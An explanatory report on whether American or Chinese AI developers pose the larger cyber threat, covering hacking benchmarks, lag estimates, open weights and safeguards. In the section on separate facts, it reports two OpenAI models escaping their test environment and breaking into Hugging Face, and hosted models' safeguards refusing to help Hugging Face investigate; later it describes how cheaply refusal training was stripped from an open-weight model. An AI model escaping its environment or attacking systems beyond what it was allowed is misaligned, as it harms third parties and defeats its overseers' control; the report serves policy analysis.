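# Whether American AI labs or Chinese and other foreign developers pose the larger cyber threat

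## The question, the developers and the two arguments

AI models can now do much of a hacker's work, including finding software flaws, writing code to exploit them, and carrying an attack through a company's network with little human help. The strongest models come from American companies, which mostly run them on their own servers and decide who may use them. Chinese companies are some months behind and often publish their models for anyone to download. Governments, security researchers and the companies disagree about which group poses the larger cyber threat. The answer affects policy, such as whether Washington should hold back American releases or act against Chinese ones.

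The dispute sharpened in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counts Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps the institute has seen. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that by June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, was warning that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months away. That same month the US government put Mythos under export controls, and the Chinese company Z.ai published a model that came within months of the best American ones.

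### The developers

Three American companies build most frontier models, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time. Anthropic makes the Claude family, which includes Mythos. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it, and Google makes Gemini.

*Red Lines* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts seven leading Chinese developers. The four that matter most here are Z.ai (also called Zhipu), which makes the GLM models; Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup that makes the Kimi models; DeepSeek; and Alibaba, the e-commerce group, which makes the Qwen models. The other three are Baidu, MiniMax and Tencent. "Foreign" in this debate nearly always means Chinese, because developers elsewhere play a small part. They include Tokyo's Sakana AI, whose product switches between other companies' models, and Milan's Domyn.

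### Closed and open-weight models

Training an AI model produces weights, the billions of numbers that effectively make up the model (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private. Customers send requests to the company's servers, so the company can monitor what they do, refuse a request or cut off an account. Measures against misuse are called safeguards. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, as well as filters, monitoring and bans outside the model. A developer can be stricter still by offering vetted access, which means releasing a model only to users it has checked, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

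The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can then download, run and alter the model. The weights may be published some time after the model is launched. Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro available on its own service in October 2026, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by 4 November. Until the weights are published, the developer has the same control over the model as over a closed one. Afterwards, according to AISI, the developer permanently loses the power to monitor users, improve safeguards or withdraw the model, because copies circulate on private machines and their owners can remove the refusals. AISI also lists benefits, such as letting a hospital or a bank run the model without sending its data to anyone, adapt it to a narrow task, and rely on it not to change or disappear.

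Distillation is training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities, and American companies accuse several Chinese developers of distilling their models. Lag is the time between the release of a leading model and the release of a rival that performs as well on the same tests. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to look for flaws and repair them before similar ability reaches everyone. In mid-2026 it estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking.

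### What a hacking model has to be able to do

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find flaws in software, turn them into attacks and move through a network without permission. Testers often measure these skills separately, so a claim that a model "can hack" may refer to only one.

Finding flaws comes first. A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its programmers did not intend. Defenders want to find flaws as much as attackers do. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on AI competition with China, reports that the makers of the Firefox browser, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025.

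A flaw does no damage until someone writes an exploit, which is code or input that uses the flaw to make a system do what the attacker wants. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and records how far the model gets in exploiting them. At the lower levels, the model reaches the faulty code and crashes the program. At higher levels, it can read and write the program's memory at will, and then change the order in which the program carries out its instructions. At the top level, it can run any code it likes, which amounts to hijacking the target. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, rates this as the most severe outcome in exploit development.

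Even a good exploit may leave most of an attack still to do. The research group Epoch AI used Z.ai's GLM-5.3 to build a web page that let an attacker take files from the computer of anyone who opened it in Firefox. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that the attacker must still plant such a page and get people to visit it. An attack on a company usually takes a longer intrusion, in which the attacker gains a foothold, collects passwords and moves from machine to machine towards something valuable. Testers measure this ability on a cyber range, a simulated computer network with flaws built in. One of AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need some 20 hours to complete it. The range has no active defenders, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms, so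 success there is evidence about attacks on small, badly protected networks but only weak evidence about attacks on well-guarded ones.

### Three facts that the debate merges

People who call "Chinese AI" or "American AI" a cyber threat often fail to distinguish between where the model's developer trained it, whether its weights are public, and who is using it. An incident in July 2026 shows that these are separate questions. During an internal test, two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with hosted frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware. Sherman (2026) observes in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals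 about US-China AI interdependence* that a Chinese model was the best defence an American company found against an attack by American models.

Where a model is trained largely determines which government can give its developer orders. Whether anyone can still monitor or withdraw the model depends on whether its weights have been published. The user determines what the model does on a given day, at least when it does what the user wants, but OpenAI's models in July did not do what their user wanted.

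Chinese developers don't always release their weights either. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Alibaba has kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed. Anthropic's paper also describes Chinese labs as moving away from publishing their best models.

### Four meanings of "larger threat"

People can agree on every fact about these models and still disagree about which country's developers pose the larger threat if they measure threat differently.

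One possible measure is the highest capability in existence, whoever holds it and whether or not outsiders can use it. This includes unreleased models and what released models could do without their safeguards. UK AISI / CAISI measured roughly this when they tested American closed models with the providers' safeguards switched off, although the versions on public sale keep them on. But nobody outside a company or government can be sure what it has. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, says the Chinese may well "have things privately that are really, really good", but no public test can confirm or refute this.

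A second meaning is the capability that attackers can use. For a closed model, this is what remains after safeguards are applied, which may be close to nothing for criminals without access to a vetted model. For an open-weight model, it is nearly everything the model can do, since a capable user can remove the refusals. Usable capability also depends on money and skill. A model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, with some three trillion parameters (or weights), will not run on a laptop, and a skilled user can get more out of a small model by building better software around it. The security technologist Bruce Schneier argues in Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) that cheap open models can equal frontier models when paired with a sophisticated "harness", the software that directs a model and connects it to tools. If Schneier is right, ranking models without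 their harnesses understates the capability attackers have.

These two measures can differ widely for the same model. In April 2026, Mythos Preview was at or near the top of known capability, but it added almost nothing to what an ordinary criminal could use.

Another measure is the harm recorded so far, in attacks and accidents. It relies on events rather than forecasts, but the record is lopsided. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to hunt for unknown flaws. It could do so because the group's requests passed through its servers. Nobody has a similar view of what people do with a downloaded copy of GLM or Kimi, so a count of known incidents will tend to overstate closed models' share of the harm. The Claude case could also be counted under either country, since the model was American and its users spoke Chinese.

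The last meaning is marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what attackers could already do with other tools. A dangerous open-weight model can have a low marginal risk if attackers already have another one just as good. Axios applied this reasoning to Mythos in June 2026, noting that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without it.

Lambert, who writes about open models, goes further and thinks that even a leak of Mythos's weights in April would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said at the time that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". They disagree largely about how quickly people repair flaws compared with how quickly attackers exploit them. After a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026, Lambert largely stood by the original claim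 but admitted to being nervous about it.

A marginal-risk estimate depends on its baseline. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes a statement in which Moonshot says that it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Meeting that aim would not necessarily keep marginal risk at zero, because the absolute frontier includes closed models that most attackers cannot use. An open-weight model could stay well below that frontier and still give criminals far more capability than they had before its release.

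CNAS objects to all relative measures and wants to judge Chinese models by what they can do, however far they trail American ones. It argues that a model that can run a cyber campaign by itself is dangerous whether or not a better one exists. This argument is a useful correction to the habit of assuming that a model is safe because it lags, but it cannot settle which threat is larger, because that question requires comparing the two.

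### The case against American labs

The argument that American labs are the larger threat has three premises.

1. American labs build the strongest offensive cyber capability before anyone else does.
2. That capability causes harm, either because people misuse it or because the labs lose control of it by accident.
3. Rivals reach the same capability sooner because the American labs got there first.

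Different people supply different parts of this argument. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, cited Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking that puts China's critical infrastructure at risk. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen neither alleged that either model had been used against China nor mentioned China's own hacking. Chen's article therefore addresses the premise about capability but gives no evidence of harm.

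The clearest statement of the danger of accidents comes from Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now directs a research centre at Georgetown University. In *Helen Toner: the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026) argues that American policy concentrates on the release of models and overlooks how companies use them internally before then. On her account, a model can do damage before it has any customers, so vetting customers would not help. Toner makes no comparison with China, and a Chinese lab testing an equally strong model could have the same accident. Her argument counts against American labs in particular only while they have the strongest models.

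The premise about rivals is the hardest to judge, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. American labs may speed up their competitors by giving them outputs to distil, by showing that a capability is achievable, or by frightening another country into wanting its own. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports an example of this fear from Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, in whose view Mythos had become a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not leave in American hands alone. Anthropic answers that somebody was going to be first, and that if a Chinese lab had built a Mythos-level model before an American one, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first use of it against American infrastructure. Anthropic also concedes that a close race puts pressure on companies in both countries to release models faster and with less care. It concludes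 that the United States should widen its lead, but a critic of the labs could take the concession as evidence that racing is itself part of the threat.

### The case against foreign developers

The opposing argument does not need Chinese models to be the best. It needs four other things to be true.

1. Foreign models are strong enough to do serious harm.
2. Nobody can control a model once its developer has published the weights.
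3. Attackers use these models.
4. American rules cannot reach them.

CNAS makes this case most fully. It holds that Chinese systems can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations. That premise has become easier to defend since the paper appeared in June 2026. In AISI tests that Martin reported in December, Kimi K3.1 Pro did as well as Mythos 5 on new cyber ranges. CNAS describes two ways the models endanger the United States. The Chinese state can use them directly, and they can spread to anyone in the world. These are separate arguments, because the first applies to closed Chinese models as much as to open ones, and the second applies to any equally strong open-weight model, including an American one.

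Anthropic also makes the case, though it has a commercial interest because the companies it criticises sell cheaper competitors to its products. It reports that the Chinese military is already buying commercial models, including DeepSeek's, for cyber offence among other purposes. It adds that publishing a model's weights makes the model available to any state or criminal group, whatever safeguards the developer put in.

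The premise about American rules is surely right about copies already in circulation, but it is doubtful for models that developers have yet to train. Schneier argues in his essay that most controls stop at the border and do not affect models that people run on their own machines. He takes this as a reason to arm defenders and does not rank China as the greater threat. But Anthropic assumes in its own proposal that American rules reach Chinese developers quite effectively before a model is trained, through export controls on the chips they need for training. In October 2026, Beijing also proposed its own export controls on AI-driven tools for making malware, AsiaOne reported.

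### The view that country is the wrong way to sort models

Sherman, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, rejects the choice between the two. Sherman accepts that Chinese models could contain hidden backdoors and that the Chinese government uses AI in offensive cyber operations, but disputes that this justifies sorting models into good and bad by country of origin. In July, a ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the American models that had refused to help. Sherman wants policymakers to ask how a given model performs in a given situation, and to test this with benchmarks that draw on the experience of working security staff.

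Schneier takes nearly the same position on technical grounds. He argues in Foreign Policy that nothing in the Hugging Face break-in was unique to OpenAI or Anthropic and that many models could have done it. This claim is stronger than Sherman's. It is about what models can do, so researchers can test it, though the results may differ between finding flaws and carrying out a long intrusion.

CNAS would reply that a model's origin matters because of the government behind its developer. It describes a Chinese party-state that tolerates no independent centres of power and treats AI as a tool of statecraft, and no benchmark will show whether a government intends to use a company's model. This objection is fair when the concern is the Chinese state, but much weaker when the concern is criminals, who can download an open model whatever its origin. For criminal misuse, country has been a rough proxy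 for openness, because the leading Chinese developers have mostly published their weights while the leading American ones have kept theirs private. The proxy is useful only while those practices last, and Alibaba has already departed from them.

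## How far Chinese models trail American ones at hacking

The leading models mostly score close together in hacking tests, as they should if Schneier is right that many models could have broken into Hugging Face. In tests published between July and December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight models generally did as well as American models four to seven months older. But OpenAI's newest models have since broken into a simulated network that the best Chinese model AISI has tested failed to break into.

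### How testers measure the lag

Testers measure the lag by finding the older rival whose score is closest to the new model's and counting the months between the two releases. AISI compares open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons were nearly equivalent in 2026, but AISI's estimates leave out any stronger models that Chinese companies keep closed.

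The simplest score is the share of short tasks that a model solves. AISI used 70 such tasks in July, which included finding and exploiting flaws, attacking websites, breaking codes and working out what a compiled program does. It grades each task by the experience a person would need to solve it. Eighteen require a general technical background, 25 require one to three years in security, 19 require three to ten years and 8 require more than ten.

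On a cyber range, testers usually report the average number of attack steps a model completes. The model must complete the steps in order, so one hard step can keep it from reaching later ones it might have managed. AISI adds that a stall could mean the model lacked hacking skill or could not stay on track through a long task.

CAISI, the American institute, combines results from several tests on a single scale. It adapts item response theory, which estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from which models solved which tasks. A model that leads another by 400 points has ten times the odds of solving a task, and a lead of *d* points multiplies the odds by 10^(*d*/400). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 and a 90% chance is odds of 9.

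If a model is 200 points below the leader, its odds of solving a task are the leader's odds divided by 10^(1/2), or about 3.16. When the leader solves a task half the time, its odds are 1, so the weaker model's odds are 0.316, which is a probability of 0.316 ÷ 1.316, or about 24%. The same gap leaves the weaker model at 74% on an easier task that the leader solves 90% of the time, and at about 3% on a hard one that the leader solves 10% of the time.

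CAISI plots these scores against release dates. The vertical distance between two models on the chart is the difference in ability, and the horizontal distance from a Chinese model back to the American trend line is its lag. After a sudden American advance, a Chinese model can be as many months behind as its predecessor was but much further behind in ability. Something like this happened in the summer of 2026.

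### The tests of July 2026

AISI tested two open-weight models for its July estimate, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and gave each model five attempts at each of the 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June, scored about the same at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models released from January to September 2025.

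The lag was longer on "The Last Ones", the 32-step range, where each model had ten runs. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a frontier model in hacking. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because it has only a few ranges.

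Still, one would expect a longer lag on ranges. Suppose an attack needs ten successful steps in a row, and the stronger model succeeds at each step 90% of the time and the weaker one 74%, as in the easier case above. Without retries, the stronger model completes the whole attack 35% of the time and the weaker one 5%. Real models retry, which shrinks the difference, but a small disadvantage in reliability still adds up over 32 steps.

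CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found the model similar to Opus 4.6, using different tests. One was ExploitBench, which covers 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The other was CTF-Archive, a collection of hard "capture the flag" puzzles in which the solver must break into a program to recover hidden text.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
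| DeepSeek V4 Pro | no score | 32% (estimate) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

The evidence for the DeepSeek figure is thin because CAISI ran the model on only some of the puzzles and inferred its results on the rest. Even the order of the American models in the table depends on the test, since GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview at the puzzles but clearly lost to it at exploits.

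Chinese companies have not always led among open-weight models. In an earlier CAISI evaluation, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss solved 49.5% of Cybench, another set of hacking puzzles, while Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.1 each solved 40%. OpenAI's closed GPT-5 solved 73.5%.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the British and American institutes published a joint assessment a week later. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. The leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). At the test's top level, where an exploit can run any code the attacker likes, UK AISI / CAISI found that Kimi K3 succeeded on none of the 41 flaws and the leading American models on an average of 20. On the range called "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading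 American models. It finished the range in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models had finished it in six and seven.

The institutes called this "significantly below" the frontier, and in ability it was, but Kimi K3 looks much closer when the gap is measured in months. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish "The Last Ones", which it did in three of ten runs. That was in April, and Kimi K3 finished it three months later. Meanwhile, the American models had kept improving. By mid-May, a newer version of Mythos Preview was finishing the range in six of ten runs and had also completed "Cooling Tower", a second range that no model had solved before (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models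 by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was particularly weak at exploits.

### GLM-5.3 and exploits

Z.ai targeted this weakness when it trained GLM-5.3, which it launched in August. The model practised cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). According to Z.ai's own figures in *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), GLM-5.3 narrowly beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a test called CyberGym, by 84.5% to 83.8%. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4%, more than double GLM-5.2's score.

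CyberGym measures how well a model finds flaws that are already known, which is only one part of hacking, so GLM-5.3's result does not mean that it had overtaken the American models. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) notes that the model did less well than Western ones on other security tests. The ExploitBench gain looks solid, since Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that the model's ability to develop exploits had more than doubled, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026).

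In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

Anthropic's researchers came to a similar view twelve days later. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared the model with Mythos Preview and concluded that both were strong at building complete exploits without human help. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, figures repeated in Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026). That difference is too small to mean much, because two equally good models would differ by six or more successes over half the time if the attempts were independent. Anthropic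 has an interest in warning about Chinese open-weight models, but it had less reason to announce that one of them nearly equalled a model it had thought too dangerous to sell. Mythos Preview appeared in April and GLM-5.3 in August, which also agrees with CAISI's estimate.

GLM-5.3 did less well on longer attacks. The security company Irregular gave it 13 scenarios, modelled on real incidents, in which it had to choose a route through a network, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover when something failed. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, it used a foothold in one application to reach internal services, opened new paths between machines and wrote its own tools for extracting data.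 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment by Irregular. The two sets of scenarios differed, so the results can't be used to calculate a lag, but they fit the pattern of Chinese models being weaker at long attacks than at short tasks.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the newest American models

By December that pattern was less clear. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's October model with Anthropic's June model on three new ranges. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both models used the same surrounding software and standard hacking tools, without internet access. AISI ran Mythos 5 without its safeguards and Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot released it.

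The easiest range, "Doing Life", is a small company network with better protection than "The Last Ones". Every machine runs antivirus software, and the weaker ways of logging in are disabled. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Martin reported that on a harder version of the network, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close but never finished. Neither model completed the hardest range, "Zero Energy".

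AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had "broadly held". The lag from June to October is four months, or five counting to November, when Moonshot published the weights. It is arguably longer, because Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes Mythos 5 as only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in cyber benchmarks. If Kimi K3.1 Pro has reached a level that Anthropic had nearly reached in April, it is closer to six months behind.

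A week earlier, AISI had published results for OpenAI's models on Zero Energy. Most ranges contain a planted route for the attacker to find, but AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a company network with no such route and a security design that had passed a review. GPT-6.2 Astra still completed the attack in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

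Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a set-up mistake gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and that AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards. The head start makes the result less impressive in absolute terms, but it probably doesn't explain why the Astra models succeeded nearly every time and the other models AISI tested never did. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now.

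It is accurate to say that a Chinese model "matches Mythos", but by December 2026 Mythos 5 was no longer the leading American model. The lag of four to six months is how long Chinese developers took to reach an earlier American level, not how long they will need to reach the Astra models. AISI likewise warned in July that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. They did repeat it within about six months, which is some reason to expect that they will also repeat the jump made by the Astra models.

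### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement comes from partial credit. ExploitBench records 16 signs of progress for each flaw, and CAISI reports the share of these that a model achieves, so Kimi K3 could score 32% without once achieving full code execution, the most severe kind of exploit. The leading American models scored a little over twice as high, but led by 20 to 0 on full code execution. That count is more relevant to unskilled attackers, who can do little with an incomplete exploit. A skilled attacker might be able to complete it by hand, which makes the partial score more informative in their case.

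Percentages from different testers can't be compared directly. Mythos Preview scored 57% in CAISI's exploit test and 14% in Anthropic's, because CAISI's counts progress and Anthropic's counts working exploits. Results can also vary on the same test. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint assessment.

Limits on how long a model may work also affect test results. Testers set these limits in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's limit on "The Last Ones" is 100 million tokens per run, and in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) it found that results were still improving beyond that point. A model that needs many tokens to think may therefore run out before it has shown what it can do. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different*, an independent set of hacking tests, argues that most real users are limited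 by cost rather than by an arbitrary number of tokens. Chinese models are usually cheaper per token, so an equal budget would let them work for longer. Token limits seem to matter less on short tasks. When AISI raised its limit for those tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro still matched the same American models.

Testers may also fail to draw out a model's full ability. Doing so, which researchers call elicitation, can mean rewriting instructions, choosing tools or changing the software that directs the model. AISI made no special effort of this kind with the open-weight models in July and said that it had probably underestimated them slightly. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro did not improve much on earlier open-weight models by itself, but that combining it with Z.ai's GLM-5.1 produced a material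 improvement. A test that runs one model at a time in a standard set-up would miss this improvement, which an attacker could get by combining models.

Although these problems make Chinese models look weaker than they are, memorisation can make them look stronger. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which it could compare with the altered version. Irregular has seen closed models do this as well, so the effect on the lag is uncertain. Memorisation is still a reason to be careful with any high score for finding flaws in well-known software, including Z.ai's on CyberGym.

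Chance could explain the gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 on Doing Life. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from 7% to 65%, and two in ten with a rate from 3% to 56%. If both models had a true rate of 25%, they would still get different scores about four times in five. AISI was therefore right to call them comparable, and the result doesn't show a Chinese lead. One model could still be much better than the other, because a model that succeeds half the time will get three or fewer successes in about one in six sets of ten attempts. Chance can't explain the largest gaps, such as none of 41 flaws against 20, or the difference between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy.

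The best estimate is still close to AISI's four to seven months. Disagreements over whether the lag is four months or six are mostly about how to measure it.

### Whether the lag matters

CNAS is right to disregard the lag only if a model behind the frontier is about as dangerous as it would be if no better model existed. That depends on what defenders do with the better model.

Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before similar models were widely available. Once the makers have fixed a flaw and users have installed the fix, an attacker who gets a similar model four months later gains nothing from finding it. In such cases the lag protects users, and a measure of absolute capability would not reflect that protection.

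But a head start of four months searching with the best American model still left plenty of flaws for a Chinese model to find. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 and its partners found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS. Of these, 1,097 were of medium or high severity, and some were about 40 years old. Anthropic's partners may have already found some of them and been waiting for a fix.

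Many attacks don't depend on new flaws. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single difficult task holds back most cybercrime, and that criminals would gain most from a private model that can help with many ordinary tasks. They could supervise teams of hacking agents that break into networks, keep their access and spread further. GLM-5.2 might already be good enough for this, which would make Mythos irrelevant. The argument is plausible, but it is a forecast. Blanco, citing Lambert, notes that by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights of the stronger GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to that model. This is weak evidence of safety, since Z.ai has no record of how downloaded copies are used, but it does count against the idea that harm follows automatically from capability.

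CNAS's argument therefore works best for organisations that are slow to repair their systems. A company that will not install a fix for a year is equally exposed whether attackers get the necessary model in April or August. For a browser maker that can find and fix flaws within weeks, four months may be most of the protection it has. The lag also doesn't help defenders who lack access to the better model or the staff to act on its findings. A Lawfare column draws a similar conclusion and urges governments to prepare for everyone to have a model as good as Mythos 5 running on a desktop computer. Kimi K3.1 Pro is already that capable, but it is too large to run on a desktop.

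### What a model some months behind can already attack

The most likely targets are small, badly protected company networks. The British and American institutes concluded from Kimi K3's single success on the "The Last Ones" range that it could attack such networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The range starts after the attacker has gained access, so a criminal would still need a stolen password, a successful phishing email or an exploit.

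Doing Life suggests that basic precautions don't remove the danger. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat a network with antivirus software on every machine in three of ten attempts. A criminal can try many companies, and if the 30% success rate held in the real world, an attacker who tried ten similar networks would have a 97% chance of getting through at least one.

It might well not hold, because these ranges, like "The Last Ones", have no active defenders. AISI said that neither of the December ranges "necessarily shows a model could compromise a well-defended network". The same limit applies to the American results, including those on Zero Energy. It also leaves the lag uncertain where stealth is needed, because a test that doesn't count alarms can't show whether American models are better than Chinese ones at avoiding them.

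Unpatched software is another likely target. ExploitBench tests this almost directly, because it gives the model the patch for each flaw. An attacker has the same information on the day a company publishes a security update, and can study the patch to work out how to attack anyone who hasn't installed it. In July, Kimi K3 could not turn any of these flaws into full control of the program. By September, GLM-5.3 was producing working exploits about as often as Mythos Preview. This shortens the time defenders can safely wait before installing an update.

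Models that anyone can download still seem unable to hack networks as carefully designed as Zero Energy. If the usual lag holds, that will change between March and June 2027, four to seven months after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The NCSC similarly expects open-weight models to match the abilities of today's best closed models during 2027.

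## Who can use the models, and what stops misuse

Most attackers cannot use the top-scoring American models in the form that the testers used. The British and American institutes switched off the providers' filters, which exposed hacking abilities that The Decoder calls nearly impossible to reach through public interfaces. How much of a model's capability an attacker can use depends largely on the developer's safeguards if the model is closed, and mostly on hardware, money and skill if its weights are public.

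### How closed developers control access

CAISI calls trained refusals "model-level safeguards" and measures outside the model, such as filters, "system-level safeguards". A company that runs a model on its own servers can use both. It can check its records to spot an account whose requests look harmless one by one but add up to a break-in. If someone finds a way round the safeguards, the company can close the gap for every user at once.

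Filtering requests is difficult in cybersecurity because defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. A security team may need a working exploit to learn how serious a flaw is. Anthropic deals with this by offering one model in two forms. Ordinary customers get Claude Fable 5. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, describe Mythos as a version of Fable without the cybersecurity safeguards, available only to vetted organisations. OpenAI has a comparable restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, both companies make organisations register before they can use the models best at exploiting flaws.

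The developer of a closed model can loosen or tighten its rules after release. Axios reported that in June 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive. On 8 December Anthropic announced that it was banning all customers from using Claude to help break encryption. Martin notes that this followed reports of pressure on AI companies from the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service. A developer can also withdraw a model. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 in June, when the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to citizens, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*.

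Vetted access is less useful to defenders who need help before they have been vetted, since a company in the middle of a break-in has little time to apply for access. Hugging Face was in this position in July, when American models would not analyse the attack on its systems.

### What publication gives up for good

Filters, monitoring, bans, vetted access and withdrawal all stop working once someone has downloaded a copy of the model. If Z.ai banned a customer from its own service, the customer could still run GLM-5.3 on a rented machine.

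The only safeguard that comes with the weights is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and AISI warns that people who have the weights can often reverse this training easily. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers did so with GLM-5.3 for about $4,400 of computing. The altered model refused between 2% and 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%, and did no worse on science questions. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. Most attackers would not have to pay even that, because other people had put modified versions online within days of the model's release.

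### How the safeguards did in tests

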